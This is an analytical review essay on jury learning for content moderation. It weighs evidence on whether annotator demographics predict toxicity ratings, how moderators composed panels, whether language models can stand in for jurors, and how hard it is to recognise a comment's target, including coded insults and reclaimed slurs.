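Adding demographics to past ratings made the predictions slightly worse in all four of Jaggi's models, by 0.02 or 0.03. This fits Orlikowski's result, and Jaggi's demographics included race and politics. But adding demographics to survey answers improved the predictions by 0.02 to 0.06. When the models already had both past ratings and survey answers, true demographics improved three of them by only 0.01 and the best one by 0.08. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that individual ratings can be predicted effectively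 without demographic data, though their best result used it.

Identity increased the error in Fleisig's column, which seems to point the other way, but "identity" there was an arbitrary code for each distinct set of survey answers and traits. The researchers suspect that a language model makes better use of descriptions than of codes. Fewer than 9% of the sets belonged to more than one annotator, so a complete profile nearly identifies the person. The error of 0.69 for the model that received complete profiles is therefore weak evidence about broad groups such as women or conservatives.

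### When the comment is about the juror's group

An average over all comments can hide the effect of a trait that matters for only some of them. Race may be a weak predictor of how someone rates an insult between gamers but a much stronger one of how they rate a racial slur. This is the best argument for choosing jurors by trait, and the studies above mostly didn't test it.

Fleisig and colleagues looked at annotators who belonged to the group that a comment targeted, using a system that identifies the group automatically. Using demographics and survey answers reduced the error on those annotators' average rating from 0.76 to 0.59, about twice the reduction for all annotators, which was from 0.49 to 0.41. Some of this difference may arise because only a few of a comment's five raters usually belong to the group it targets, and an average of one or two people depends heavily on who they are.

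In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) built a model around the relationship between annotator and target. It has one small module for each annotator race and one for each target race, and adds their outputs. They tested how well it predicted the judgements of annotators from the targeted group. On Kumar's data, a version trained on one merged label per racial group reached a macro F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for a model that used only the target's race and 0.60 for one that wrote the annotator's race into the text.

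Judging by these figures, considering the annotator's race and the target's race together seems to help. How much it helps is unclear, because the three models also differ in structure and the researchers didn't compare any of them with a model of individual annotators. They did use a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, to test whether merging each group's labels loses anything. Macro F1 was 0.65 when they trained on every member's own label and 0.64 when they used one label per group. The difference is tiny, but it doesn't support treating a group as having one opinion.

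Xu and colleagues also built demographic structure into a model. Their model has several small networks, called experts, and sends each rating to two or three of them based on the comment, the annotator and the annotator's traits. On Kumar's data, it had lower error than every other model tested for every demographic category they examined. It did less well on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, where annotators' traits were weak predictors of their ratings.

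Xu's team retrained jury learning for comparison with their own model. It often came second on their other datasets but did much worse on Kumar's, probably because annotator overlap between the training and test data was only 40% there, compared with 85% to 92% elsewhere. Much of the jury model's accuracy comes from what it learns about individuals, and it can't learn about people whose ratings it wasn't trained on. This isn't a problem in ordinary use, since every juror comes from the training data, but it would be if an evaluator recruited new people from an under-represented group and collected their traits but not their ratings.

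The evidence for using demographics is weaker for larger language models. Xu and colleagues report that one of Meta's Llama models, which Orlikowski's team fine-tuned in 2025, outperformed text-only models but didn't benefit from descriptions of annotators' demographics. Demographic traits seem to help most when designers build groups into the model's structure and when those groups differ on the task.

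### Groups formed from the ratings themselves

If demographic groups are a rough guide to opinion, one alternative is to group people by how they rate. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for hate speech, sentiment and emotion, using 40 datasets mostly in African languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, then used a standard clustering method to sort the annotators into three groups, or occasionally five. The method needs only the labels and anonymous annotator IDs.

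Fifteen of the datasets had enough annotators to need clustering. On all fifteen, a model with one output per cluster beat a model trained on majority labels. It also beat a model with one output per annotator on eleven of them. Clusters probably help because some annotators label very little. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one person supplied 46% of the annotations and another supplied under 4%, too little to train a good model of that person alone.

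But Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the majority label. They showed that keeping different raters apart during training helps a model predict the majority label. Their result does not show whether the clusters capture minority opinions, which an evaluator choosing a panel would need to know.

The method also wouldn't work directly on Kumar's data, because almost no two annotators rated any of the same comments. An evaluator could instead cluster the jury model's predicted ratings, since the model can predict every annotator's rating of every comment. But the clusters would reflect the model's errors, including any tendency to make members of a demographic group look more alike than they are.

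Even good clusters would be hard to choose between. A platform can explain to its users why a panel has four Black jurors more easily than it could explain four jurors from cluster 2, unless someone worked out what the people in that cluster had in common. Demographic traits predict opinions only loosely, but people can understand and argue about them.

### Can a language model fill the seat?

Small groups limit jury learning, and a language model could in principle supply the missing jurors. Xu and colleagues tested this by telling four models to adopt an annotator's demographic profile, give a short reason and rate the comment. On Kumar's data, the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had an error of 0.93. Guessing the mean rating gives an error of 1.05, and the other three models did worse, with errors between 1.18 and 1.37. Gordon's model, trained on people's real ratings, had an error of 0.61.

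Simulated jurors also reintroduce the ecological fallacy. A model given only a profile cannot distinguish one 30-year-old liberal Black woman from another, so any variety in its answers comes from chance or the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that such profiles account for less than 10% of the variation in people's annotations, and that political opinions simulated this way vary less than those of real people. Twelve simulated jurors could therefore agree with each other far more than members of the group they represent do.

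A developer might instead ask a language model for a label without giving it a profile. To test whose opinions such labels match, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, and compared the labels with those of annotators whose gender, race and education were on record. The estimated chance of agreement was between 46% and 55% for every group. Which group the models agreed with more also depended on the dataset. They agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, and slightly more with non-white annotators about toxicity.

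The amount of disagreement about a text predicted the models' agreement with annotators far better than any annotator trait did, partly because a single label can't match annotators who are evenly split. The researchers also compared white annotators with everyone else combined, so opposite differences for Black and Asian annotators could have cancelled out.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion using four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They built a profile of each model's mismatches with people from cases where it chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, and compared this profile with similar ones for groups of annotators. They found that the models were consistently misaligned with particular demographic groups, and suggest that their training text is the cause.

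The two results can both be true. Brown's team measured ordinary agreement across all the texts, while Lai's focused on cases where the model disagreed with everyone. Lai's team also used much smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama. All the models in these studies are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may imitate annotators more accurately. But even a better model would need more than a demographic profile to distinguish two members of the same group.

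## Which panels do moderators choose?

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 working moderators to fill a panel. The team recruited them through a Discord server where moderators discuss their work and by approaching the moderators of major Reddit forums, and paid each $40 for an online survey of 30 to 45 minutes. Seventeen moderated on Discord, five on Reddit and two on Twitch, with some overlap. All were between 18 and 34. Twelve were white, two Asian and three multiracial. Nine were men, four were women and four were non-binary. (One person withheld their race and one their gender.)

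The survey described an imaginary social media platform, YourPlatform, that planned to rely heavily on algorithms for moderation and was choosing between a standard classifier trained on majority votes and jury learning. Each moderator saw one of five sets of comments, sampled from the Kumar dataset to cover different levels of toxicity and disagreement, and then filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation.

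The form was much simpler than the full interface, with four options for gender, seven for race and four for politics, but none for age, religion or sexual orientation. A moderator who had read a homophobic comment couldn't ask for a gay juror, and may have added a non-binary one as the nearest substitute.

Two moderators chose "Other" to mean "anyone", but the system would have looked for annotators who described themselves as "Other". Gordon's team excluded these two moderators' panels, so the results cover the remaining 16 people. The misunderstanding suggests that the form had no obvious way to leave a trait unspecified, although jury learning allows this.

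### Nine non-white jurors out of twelve

The team compared the average chosen panel with the implicit panel, the mix of people who happened to label the data.

| Trait | Significantly more seats | Significantly fewer seats | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | All six non-white options | White | – |
| Gender | Non-binary | Male, female | Other |
| Politics | Other | Independent | Liberal, conservative |

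On average, the panels moderators chose had 2.9 times the implicit panel's share of non-white jurors. The implicit panel was 74% white, while the average chosen panel had about nine non-white jurors and three white ones, almost exactly the reverse. Women also had fewer seats than on the implicit panel, even though Gordon and colleagues give women as an example of an often-harassed group that a toxicity panel might favour. The average balance between liberals and conservatives barely changed, but a few panels could still have leaned strongly left and others strongly right.

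Non-binary jurors had 31.5 times their implicit share, a large multiple of a small baseline. Non-binary people made up about 1% of Kumar's annotators and 0.46% of the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues used, so this multiple amounts to about two to four seats out of twelve.

The form probably influenced these numbers. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and equal representation depends on how many groups the form lists. Dividing twelve seats equally among seven racial options gives white jurors fewer than two seats. If the form had offered only "white" and "non-white", they would have received six.

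The moderators' panels included 5.7 of the seven racial options on average. Picking a race at random for every seat would give an average of 5.9, so that figure alone is poor evidence of careful selection. The way moderators combined traits looks more deliberate. The team counted as "non-majority" any race but white, any gender but male or female, and any politics but liberal or conservative. The panels averaged 3.9 jurors with at least two of these traits, while random picks would have produced about eight. Another 6.4 jurors had exactly one, so moderators mostly spread minority identities across different seats instead of combining them in one person.

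### What the moderators said they were doing

The moderators also explained their choices in their own words. One of the researchers read the answers, listed the themes and counted how many moderators mentioned each. A moderator could mention several.

| Theme | Moderators, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **How they composed the panel** | |
| Diversity, equal representation or fairness | 13 |
| Priority for groups targeted in the sample comments | 10 |
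| More seats for minority groups | 4 |
| Fewer seats for groups that may harm minorities | 1 |
| **Why a group got more or less voice** | |
| Its experience or knowledge of the issues | 7 |
| Its marginalisation or past harms | 6 |
| The sample comments targeted it | 4 |
| How far it would see as toxic what other groups find toxic | 3 |
| **What they expected to change** | |
| Better coverage of minority views | 8 |
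| More comments rated toxic | 6 |

The two most common aims can conflict. Equal representation gives every group a similar number of seats whatever the comments are about, while giving priority to targeted groups leaves fewer seats for everyone else. The conflict was harder to avoid because moderators had to choose one panel for the whole platform on the form. A moderator who added Black jurors after reading racist comments also added them to the panel for comments about women, religion or football.

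Three moderators gave groups more or less representation based on how they expected those groups to vote. A moderator who does this starts with a view of which comments should count as toxic and looks for people likely to share it, rather than choosing people for their experience. This can still be reasonable, for example if the moderator wants jurors who recognise insults aimed at other groups as well as their own. But the moderator has to guess how a whole group rates comments, and most demographic traits predict ratings weakly.

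These counts are a rough guide. A single reader sorted the answers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The survey may also have encouraged some of the answers. It explained majority vote and its alternative, showed people offensive comments, and then asked them to assign seats by race and gender, which many people would take as a request for a diverse panel.

### How many labels changed

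After the survey, Gordon's team ran the 16 panels through the jury model and compared its labels with a standard classifier's. On average, 13.6% of labels flipped between toxic and non-toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. The published figure combines flips in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the six moderators who expected more toxic labels were right.

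Labels flipped more often on divisive comments. Two annotators of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when its label flipped and 37.2% of the time when it didn't. With five ratings, four of the ten pairs disagree in a 4–1 split and six in a 3–2 split, so the flipped comments fell between those two splits on average, while the others were slightly less divided than 4–1. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and many comments that divided their annotators kept the same label.

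In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), Gordon estimated that about 40% of toxicity labels would flip if a different random set of annotators relabelled the data. This is much higher than 13.6%, but the two numbers measure different things. A label from a handful of real people depends heavily on who they are, whereas the jury model averages 100 simulated panels, which removes most of that random variation.

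The team also drew jurors for each panel 100 times and compared both models' predictions with the ratings those jurors had given. The jury model's error was 0.62, 41% lower than the classifier's 1.05. The classifier's error across all annotators was 0.90, so the moderators had picked people whose ratings the classifier predicted less accurately than average.

Race alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because the classifier did badly on Black annotators but no worse on Asian and Hispanic annotators than on white ones. Much of it probably came from smaller groups, such as non-binary or Native American annotators. The dataset has few of them, so repeated draws would have counted the same people many times.

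### Did the panel cause the flips, or did the model?

The 13.6% figure comes from comparing two systems that differ in training and structure as well as in who sits on the panel. They would have disagreed about some comments even if a moderator had chosen a panel identical to the implicit one.

Labels could flip because the jurors' race changed or because a different model produced the scores, and these two causes are hard to separate. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the classifier's scores follow a bell curve centred on the toxicity threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A panel that rated every comment 0.18 points higher would flip about 13.6% of the labels. A second model that was no stricter on average would flip just as many if its scores typically differed from the classifier's by 0.23 points in either direction. Moderators replaced about six white jurors with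 non-white ones, so the new jurors would have to rate comments about 0.35 points higher than the people they replaced for race to explain all the flips in this example.

Gordon's team could have settled the matter with a control that ran the jury model with twelve annotators drawn at random from the whole dataset, then changed only how the seats were allocated. The main experiment has no such comparison. Annotators disagreed more on the flipped comments, but that doesn't settle it either, because comments that divide annotators tend to score near the threshold, where any small change in a model can flip a label.

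The variation between moderators is better evidence that the choice of panel matters, because all 16 panels went through the same model. If one panel flips 10% of the classifier's labels and another flips 18%, the two must disagree on at least 8% of comments. With a standard deviation of 4.1 points, two moderators' flip rates would differ by about 4.6 points on average if the rates follow a bell curve. So if every panel was applied to the same comments, switching from one moderator's panel to another's would typically change at least 4% or 5% of labels. The figure could be much higher, up to about 27% if two typical panels never flipped the same comment.

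### Choosing without seeing a verdict

The participants filled in a survey form, although Stanford HAI describes them as moderators who "use the system". They saw sample comments but no verdicts, and the researchers ran the panels afterwards. The study therefore measured people's first idea of a good panel and didn't test what they would do if they could see the histogram, the jurors' past ratings or the counterfactual panel.

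A moderator might learn from those displays that a group votes differently than they had assumed, or might just use them to adjust the panel until it gives the verdicts they want. An experiment could distinguish the two by first recording each moderator's own rating of the comments, then every change they make to the panel.

The people who chose the panels also did not have to moderate with them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on the labels that decision-making algorithms use as stand-ins for what people want to predict, notes that Gordon's team did not examine moderation decisions or toxicity ratings once a system was in use. Moderators on a real forum have to deal with appeals and angry users, and they know which groups belong to the community. They might therefore choose a panel that resembles their members instead of one that gives similar numbers of seats to every group on a form.

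The paper doesn't report whether moderators' own traits were related to the panels they chose, which would be the most direct evidence on whether they favoured people like themselves. The averages are somewhat reassuring about race, since at least ten of the 16 moderators were white and the average panel had only three white jurors. But averages can't show whether, for example, non-binary moderators gave non-binary jurors more seats than other moderators did. Sixteen moderators are also too few to detect a weak relationship, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The moderators had also seen five different sets of comments, which could itself have made their panels differ.

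The figures above are all for moderators. Gordon's team repeated the study with everyday platform users who don't moderate, and put that version in the paper's supplementary materials. The Stanford Daily reported that the team also hoped to develop an ethical framework to help people choose the right panel, guidance that the moderators in the survey did not have.

### Changing only who decides

In later research that addresses the missing control, *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used the Kumar dataset to simulate moderation by teams with different demographics. The annotators had also said whether each comment should be allowed or removed, or that it depended on context. In each simulation, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 annotators with a given make-up, then let one team member who had rated a comment decide whether it stayed up. They ran 2,000 simulations for each make-up and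 calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group the removals eliminated.

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. The decision rule stayed the same, so this is much clearer evidence that composition can change outcomes than the 13.6% figure is. The researchers set the proportions themselves, so the result isn't evidence about which panels people choose. They also left out non-binary annotators, the group whose share grew most in the moderators' panels, because there were too few to simulate.

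Part of the effect may come from the method itself. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a Black annotator who decides on a comment may be the only Black person who rated it. If that person's toxicity rating also counts as the Black group's opinion, the decision will seem to suit the group. Chen and Lee made this overlap rarer by using a model to fill in missing decisions and letting several people vote on each comment, and they found the same pattern.

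In the simulation, with five people voting, Black annotators remained less protected than white annotators until they made up roughly 60% of the pool. For lesbian, gay and bisexual annotators, the threshold was about 70%. The moderators in Gordon's study spread nine non-white seats over six racial options, which leaves any one group far below 60%. If the simulation is right, a diverse panel can still remove less of what Black users find toxic than of what white users find toxic.

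Whether diverse panels are stricter in the simulation also depends on what the jury model is trained to predict. Chen and Lee compared judgements of the same comments and found that Asian annotators were the most likely to want a comment removed, with a predicted probability of 39%, but didn't perceive more toxicity than others. Women were also more likely than men to want removal (33% against 30%) without perceiving more toxicity. A jury model trained on toxicity ratings wouldn't capture these differences, so moderators who add Asian jurors or women in the hope of removing more comments might need a model that predicts answers about removal instead.

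*Venire* (2024) instead lets moderators choose which comments need a panel. The system, designed for Reddit, learns from moderation logs which cases are likely to divide a forum's moderators and sends those to several of them for review. In one test, participants acted as new moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum. They reviewed real comments that users had reported under one of its rules, thought aloud as they decided whether each broke the rule, and chose which to send to a panel.

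The panel in *Venire* consists of people who read the comment, so it needs no predicted ratings. Having people review every comment on a large platform would be too slow, but Gordon's study suggests this may not be necessary. More than 86% of labels were the same whether the standard classifier or a moderator's panel decided them, so a platform could reserve human panels for the comments on which the two disagree.

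## Can an evaluator tell which group a comment targets?

Most of the moderators in Gordon's study said they gave priority to the groups that their sample comments targeted. To do that, they had to recognise those groups, and Fleisig and colleagues object that not every evaluator can do so. Someone who doesn't understand a comment may not see whom it demeans, and will then leave those people off the panel. This problem is separate from confirmation bias, since even an evaluator with no preferences can miss a reference.

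An evaluator who sets one panel for a whole platform never has to identify a comment's target, but that panel will include few people from any one group. On the moderators' average panel, only one or two Black jurors would judge a comment mocking Black people. An evaluator who wants more Black jurors for that comment has to recognise its target, either by reading it or by writing a topic rule in advance, and a rule catches only the references its author knew.

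### Comments that hide their target

People rarely disagree about the target of openly hateful comments. In *DisCGen* (2023), a project on replies to hate speech, two annotators identified the targets and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The target is harder to identify in deniable comments, which could pass for ordinary opinion. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) generated 30 of these, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable," and asked 104 people in the US and Canada to judge ten each. Participants who went straight to labelling judged that a comment targeted nobody 15% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who first discussed their own background with a chatbot. The difference may be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant when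 the researchers compared participants instead of individual judgements.

Some writers hide the target with coded language. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) describes an antisemitic post on the social network Gab that uses the word "echo", an allusion to the triple brackets that antisemites put around Jewish names. In some French online circles, "Suédois" (Swedes) means people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini interpreted the word literally in a test for *ToxiFrench* (2025), and a human annotator who didn't know the code probably would have too.

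Moderators miss such references. *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns a Brazilian Facebook video in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Captions name the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid". To see that the video targets Black people, a viewer has to know that these clubs compete for young Brazilian players, many of them Black, and that rival fans have compared such players to monkeys. Meta's classifier passed the video, and Meta assigned it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

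Moderators may leave up an attack on a group because of how they read the policy, even when they have the background to recognize the target. In a 2022 case before the Oversight Board, about 40 Croatian-speaking moderators had passed a cartoon that depicted ethnic Serbs, without naming them, as rats driven out of the city of Knin. Viewers' comments showed that they understood the reference. The Board inferred that the moderators had read Meta's policy as covering only explicit comparisons, so they may have known who the target was.

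With dialect, an evaluator can see an attack that isn't there. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which often signals banter among African Americans. They also collected ratings of the emotions in 875 tweets, and found that profanity swayed outsiders more than it swayed the three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. (These were ratings of emotion, not toxicity.)

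A little context can keep evaluators from mistaking dialect for offensive language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. But outsiders can also miss an insult. The phrase "gibs me dat" mocks African American English, and a reader who doesn't recognize the phrase may take it for a misspelling or for the dialect itself.

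A comment can also target several groups. The annotators in *DisCGen* named different groups only for such comments. For example, one classified hatred of Black women under race and the other under women. An evaluator who notices only one of the targeted groups might choose a panel with no Black women. Even a single target can be hard to classify. Annotators of recorded speech in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) struggled because speakers rarely made clear whether they meant a nationality, an ethnicity or people who share a language.

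### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that some members of the insulted group now use among themselves to show pride or friendship. An evaluator can identify the group a slur refers to and still misjudge the comment. Including members of that group on the panel seems the obvious solution, because they know both uses. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether group members agree with each other in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

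The researchers recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (used against gay men) and the b-word (used against women). Six to nine annotators, all from a community that had reclaimed the slur, read each set. Two questions asked whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

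The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
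| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The highest alpha is 0.33, and researchers usually want about 0.80. The negative alpha may be misleading, because alpha can fall to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it, so most annotators may have wanted to report anyone else who used it.

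Some of the disagreement came from what people knew. Two readers gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some arose because the groups were broad. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and thought of it as belonging to gay men, so a seat for "an LGBTQ+ juror" could go to someone who feels like an outsider to the slur.

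Twenty-one people from AI networks can't represent three communities, and the researchers don't claim they do. But the participants' disagreement still shows that belonging to a community doesn't by itself determine how someone reads a slur.

The most important missing fact is who wrote the post, and choosing different jurors wouldn't supply it. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each n-word post. The average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Kumar's annotators didn't know who had written the comments either, so a jury model trained on their ratings learns from judgments about imagined authors. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to fix this, because it would support surveillance.

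### Two models in place of the evaluator's guess

Fleisig and colleagues propose a system that picks the relevant people for each comment without an evaluator. Its first model, a version of the early OpenAI language model GPT-2, generates a list of the groups a comment may harm. The researchers trained it further on Social Bias Frames, a dataset that records which groups each post targets. The model's output is free text because no fixed list could cover every possible target.

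A program then replaces different names for the same group with a standard one, so that "Latinx folks" becomes "Hispanic", and searches the descriptions of Kumar's annotators for that name. If the comment targets several groups, an annotator who belongs to at least one of them counts as a match.

The second model predicts how each of these annotators would rate the comment, using the comment's text and the annotator's traits and survey answers. In jury learning terms, the jury consists entirely of members of the target group. The average prediction estimates the group's opinion, and the variance estimates how much its members differ.

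Kumar's data don't record which groups the comments target, so the researchers read 100 comments and listed the targets themselves. The first model's list matched theirs exactly for 58 comments, partly for 23, and not at all for 19. Of the groups it missed, 33% were racial and 23% religious, though race may come first only because comments target it so often. The groups it named wrongly were most often racial (25%) or gender groups (18%).

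The true figures for coded insults are probably worse, because the researchers' reading was the answer key. An insult that neither they nor the model recognised would count as a success. Software often underrates such language. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) compared coded terms, slurs and plain group names in the same hateful sentences, and Perspective gave the coded versions the lowest toxicity scores. Models newer than GPT-2 would recognise more codes, but people invent codes to get past current software.

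For the complete system, Fleisig and colleagues compared predicted and actual ratings by annotators who belonged to the predicted target group:

| Error in predicting | Comment text only | With traits and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Its members' individual ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Ratings of comments the group found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| The variance among its members | 1.69 | 1.22 |

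The first three errors fell by between 17% and 22%. But a comment counts as toxic if its rating is 1 or higher, so an average error of 0.59 can still put many comments on the wrong side of the threshold.

The last row also indicates how much members of a targeted group disagree. A model that sees only the text predicts the same rating for everyone, and therefore no variance. Its error of 1.69 should then equal the actual average variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The same calculation for all annotators gives about 1.1, so people in a targeted group seem to disagree at least as much as annotators in general, although the two figures cover different selections of comments. The full model's estimate of this disagreement is only 28% better than assuming none.

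None of these figures accounts for the system naming the wrong target. If it decides that a comment about Jews targets women, the test checks how well it predicts women's ratings, so it can still score well. The 58% and the 0.59 therefore have to be read together, because the system often picks the wrong group, and the 0.59 measures only how well it predicts the ratings of the group it picked.

Even when an evaluator correctly identifies the targeted group, the data may not show which annotators belong to it. Kumar's survey, for example, recorded how important religion was to each annotator but not which religion they followed, so an evaluator that identifies Muslims as the target can't tell which annotators are Muslim. An evaluator using jury learning on the same data couldn't request Muslim jurors either.

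### Should the targeted group decide?

The system applies the same rule to every comment, that the group it targets is best placed to judge it, so the evaluator does not have to make a choice each time. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. The comment would harm members of that group, and they probably know most about that kind of harm. The first reason is moral, and would give them a claim to be heard even if outsiders judged just as well. The second is a factual claim that researchers can test.

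In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Asian people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, and the two panels reached different labels on 27.5% of posts. That figure alone is weak evidence that members and outsiders judge toxicity differently, because panels of three often disagree by chance. If every rater had a one-in-four chance of calling a post toxic, two panels of three from the same population would reach different majorities 26% of the time.

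When outsiders and members of the targeted group disagreed, outsiders mostly saw harm that members didn't, especially in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Letting the targeted group decide could therefore lead a platform to remove fewer comments about some groups, although some of Gordon's moderators expected their panels to be stricter.

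Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different people's labels and scored it against group members' labels. Accuracy was 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with everyone's combined and 75.2% with members' alone. Leaving out members' labels therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 points from the combined result. Leaving out outsiders' labels gained only about two posts in a test set of 669, even though members' labels were the standard.

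The experiment by Munir and colleagues offers less support. They recruited half their participants for direct experience of migration, of belonging to a minority religion, or of being a woman or a gender or sexual minority. These participants found the comments more relevant to their lives than the other half did, but didn't rate them as more or less harmful. The categories were broad, though, so a Buddhist counted as having relevant experience of a comment about halal butchers.

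People can also acquire the relevant knowledge without belonging to the group. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators who did not. Someone who monitors extremist forums may be a better juror for a new antisemitic code than a Jewish annotator who has never seen it.

The rule, applied literally, also protects groups that few people would want it to. The first model's answers included "racist" and "educated" as targets, and it would be odd to let racists decide whether a comment demeans racists. Platforms avoid this by protecting only certain traits, so whoever chooses the traits also decides which groups get a say. Meta's hateful conduct policy, for instance, covers attacks based on characteristics such as race, ethnicity and national origin.

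Comments that set two groups against each other are harder to handle, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. One comment from Munir and colleagues credits gay rights to a fight against religious conservatism and complains that "we're importing more of it". It is hostile to religious immigrants, presumably Muslims, but is framed as a defence of gay people. If the first model listed both groups, the search would find Kumar's gay annotators but no Muslims, so only gay people would judge the comment.

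Better data wouldn't solve this completely, because the system pools ratings from everyone in the named groups, so a larger group can outvote a smaller one, as in a majority vote. Suppose eight members of one group rate a comment 0.5 on average and two members of another rate it 2.5. The pooled average is 0.9, so the comment counts as non-toxic, although the smaller group finds it clearly toxic. Weighting the groups equally would raise the average to 1.5, but that choice would also need to be justified.

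The rule determines whose ratings count, but not what to do when members of that group disagree. Averaging their ratings amounts to a majority vote within the group, which can overrule either the Black users who want to keep a reclaimed word or those who want it removed. One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed wondered whether removing a slur to protect one person was worth the harm to others who use it. Fleisig and colleagues sensibly suggest treating wide disagreement as a sign that a comment needs human attention, but their model estimates that disagreement poorly, so it would miss many such comments.

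Misidentifying a comment's target is most harmful when nobody checks the result. If the system mistakes a coded insult against Jews for a remark about music, it may report no target, or report the opinion of an unrelated group that doesn't object to the comment. A low score would then look as if the people insulted had found the comment acceptable.

Fleisig and colleagues allow their predictions to be used alone or to inform a human evaluator, and informing an evaluator limits this damage. An evaluator who doesn't know the code but sees "likely target: Black people" beside the Brazilian football video can look up the reference and add jurors. An evaluator who knows the code can correct the model. If the model's prediction differs from the evaluator's judgment and neither is obviously right, the evaluator can ask people from both possible target groups to read the comment.

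## How can confirmation bias affect the choice of a panel?

An evaluator who understands exactly whom a comment targets can still choose the panel badly. Fleisig and colleagues warn that evaluators' own backgrounds may influence which jurors they pick, for instance through confirmation bias, and so influence the verdict. They raise this in half a sentence, as one reason to build a system that needs no evaluator. They tested no hypothesis about how people choose panels, so the concern is plausible but not a finding.

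Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the psychological research and defined the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief, an expectation or a hypothesis one is testing. The term usually covers people who don't realise they are doing this. A defence lawyer who knowingly gathers only the evidence for an acquittal is doing her job, whereas someone with confirmation bias builds an equally one-sided case while believing that they are weighing the evidence fairly. An evaluator who rigs a panel on purpose is therefore not showing confirmation bias in the usual sense, even if the resulting panel is the same.

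People can show confirmation bias even when they have no stake in the answer. A moderator who has defended a running joke for years has a motive to find jurors who will tolerate it. A contractor who sets up the panel for a forum he has never visited has no such motive, but he may still test his first idea only on comments where he expects it to work. Nickerson considers both kinds of bias well documented.

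### What makes a panel bad?

Some experiments on confirmation bias use questions with right answers, so researchers can tell when people get them wrong. Whether a comment is toxic often has no right answer, and a panel isn't wrong just because another panel would have labelled the comment differently. Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, meaning that they defend how it reaches decisions but don't promise that the decisions will be fair. Anyone who calls a panel bad usually has to find fault with how the evaluator chose it.

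Giving some annotators more weight than others isn't a fault in itself. Gordon et al. give the example of a community that supports LGBTQ+ people, whose moderators might want LGBTQ+ annotators to count for more. If the moderators announce this, they have made a value choice that other people can disagree with, but they have hidden nothing and haven't misread any evidence.

Some faults in a panel are clear even when nobody agrees on the labels. Suppose 40% of a gaming forum's members are women, and its founder announces that a panel of twelve will mirror the membership, which means seating five women. If he seats two, he has broken his own rule, and anyone can see this by counting. He could also seat two in good faith and still misrepresent the community, if he judged by the people who post most and concluded that 15% of members are women.

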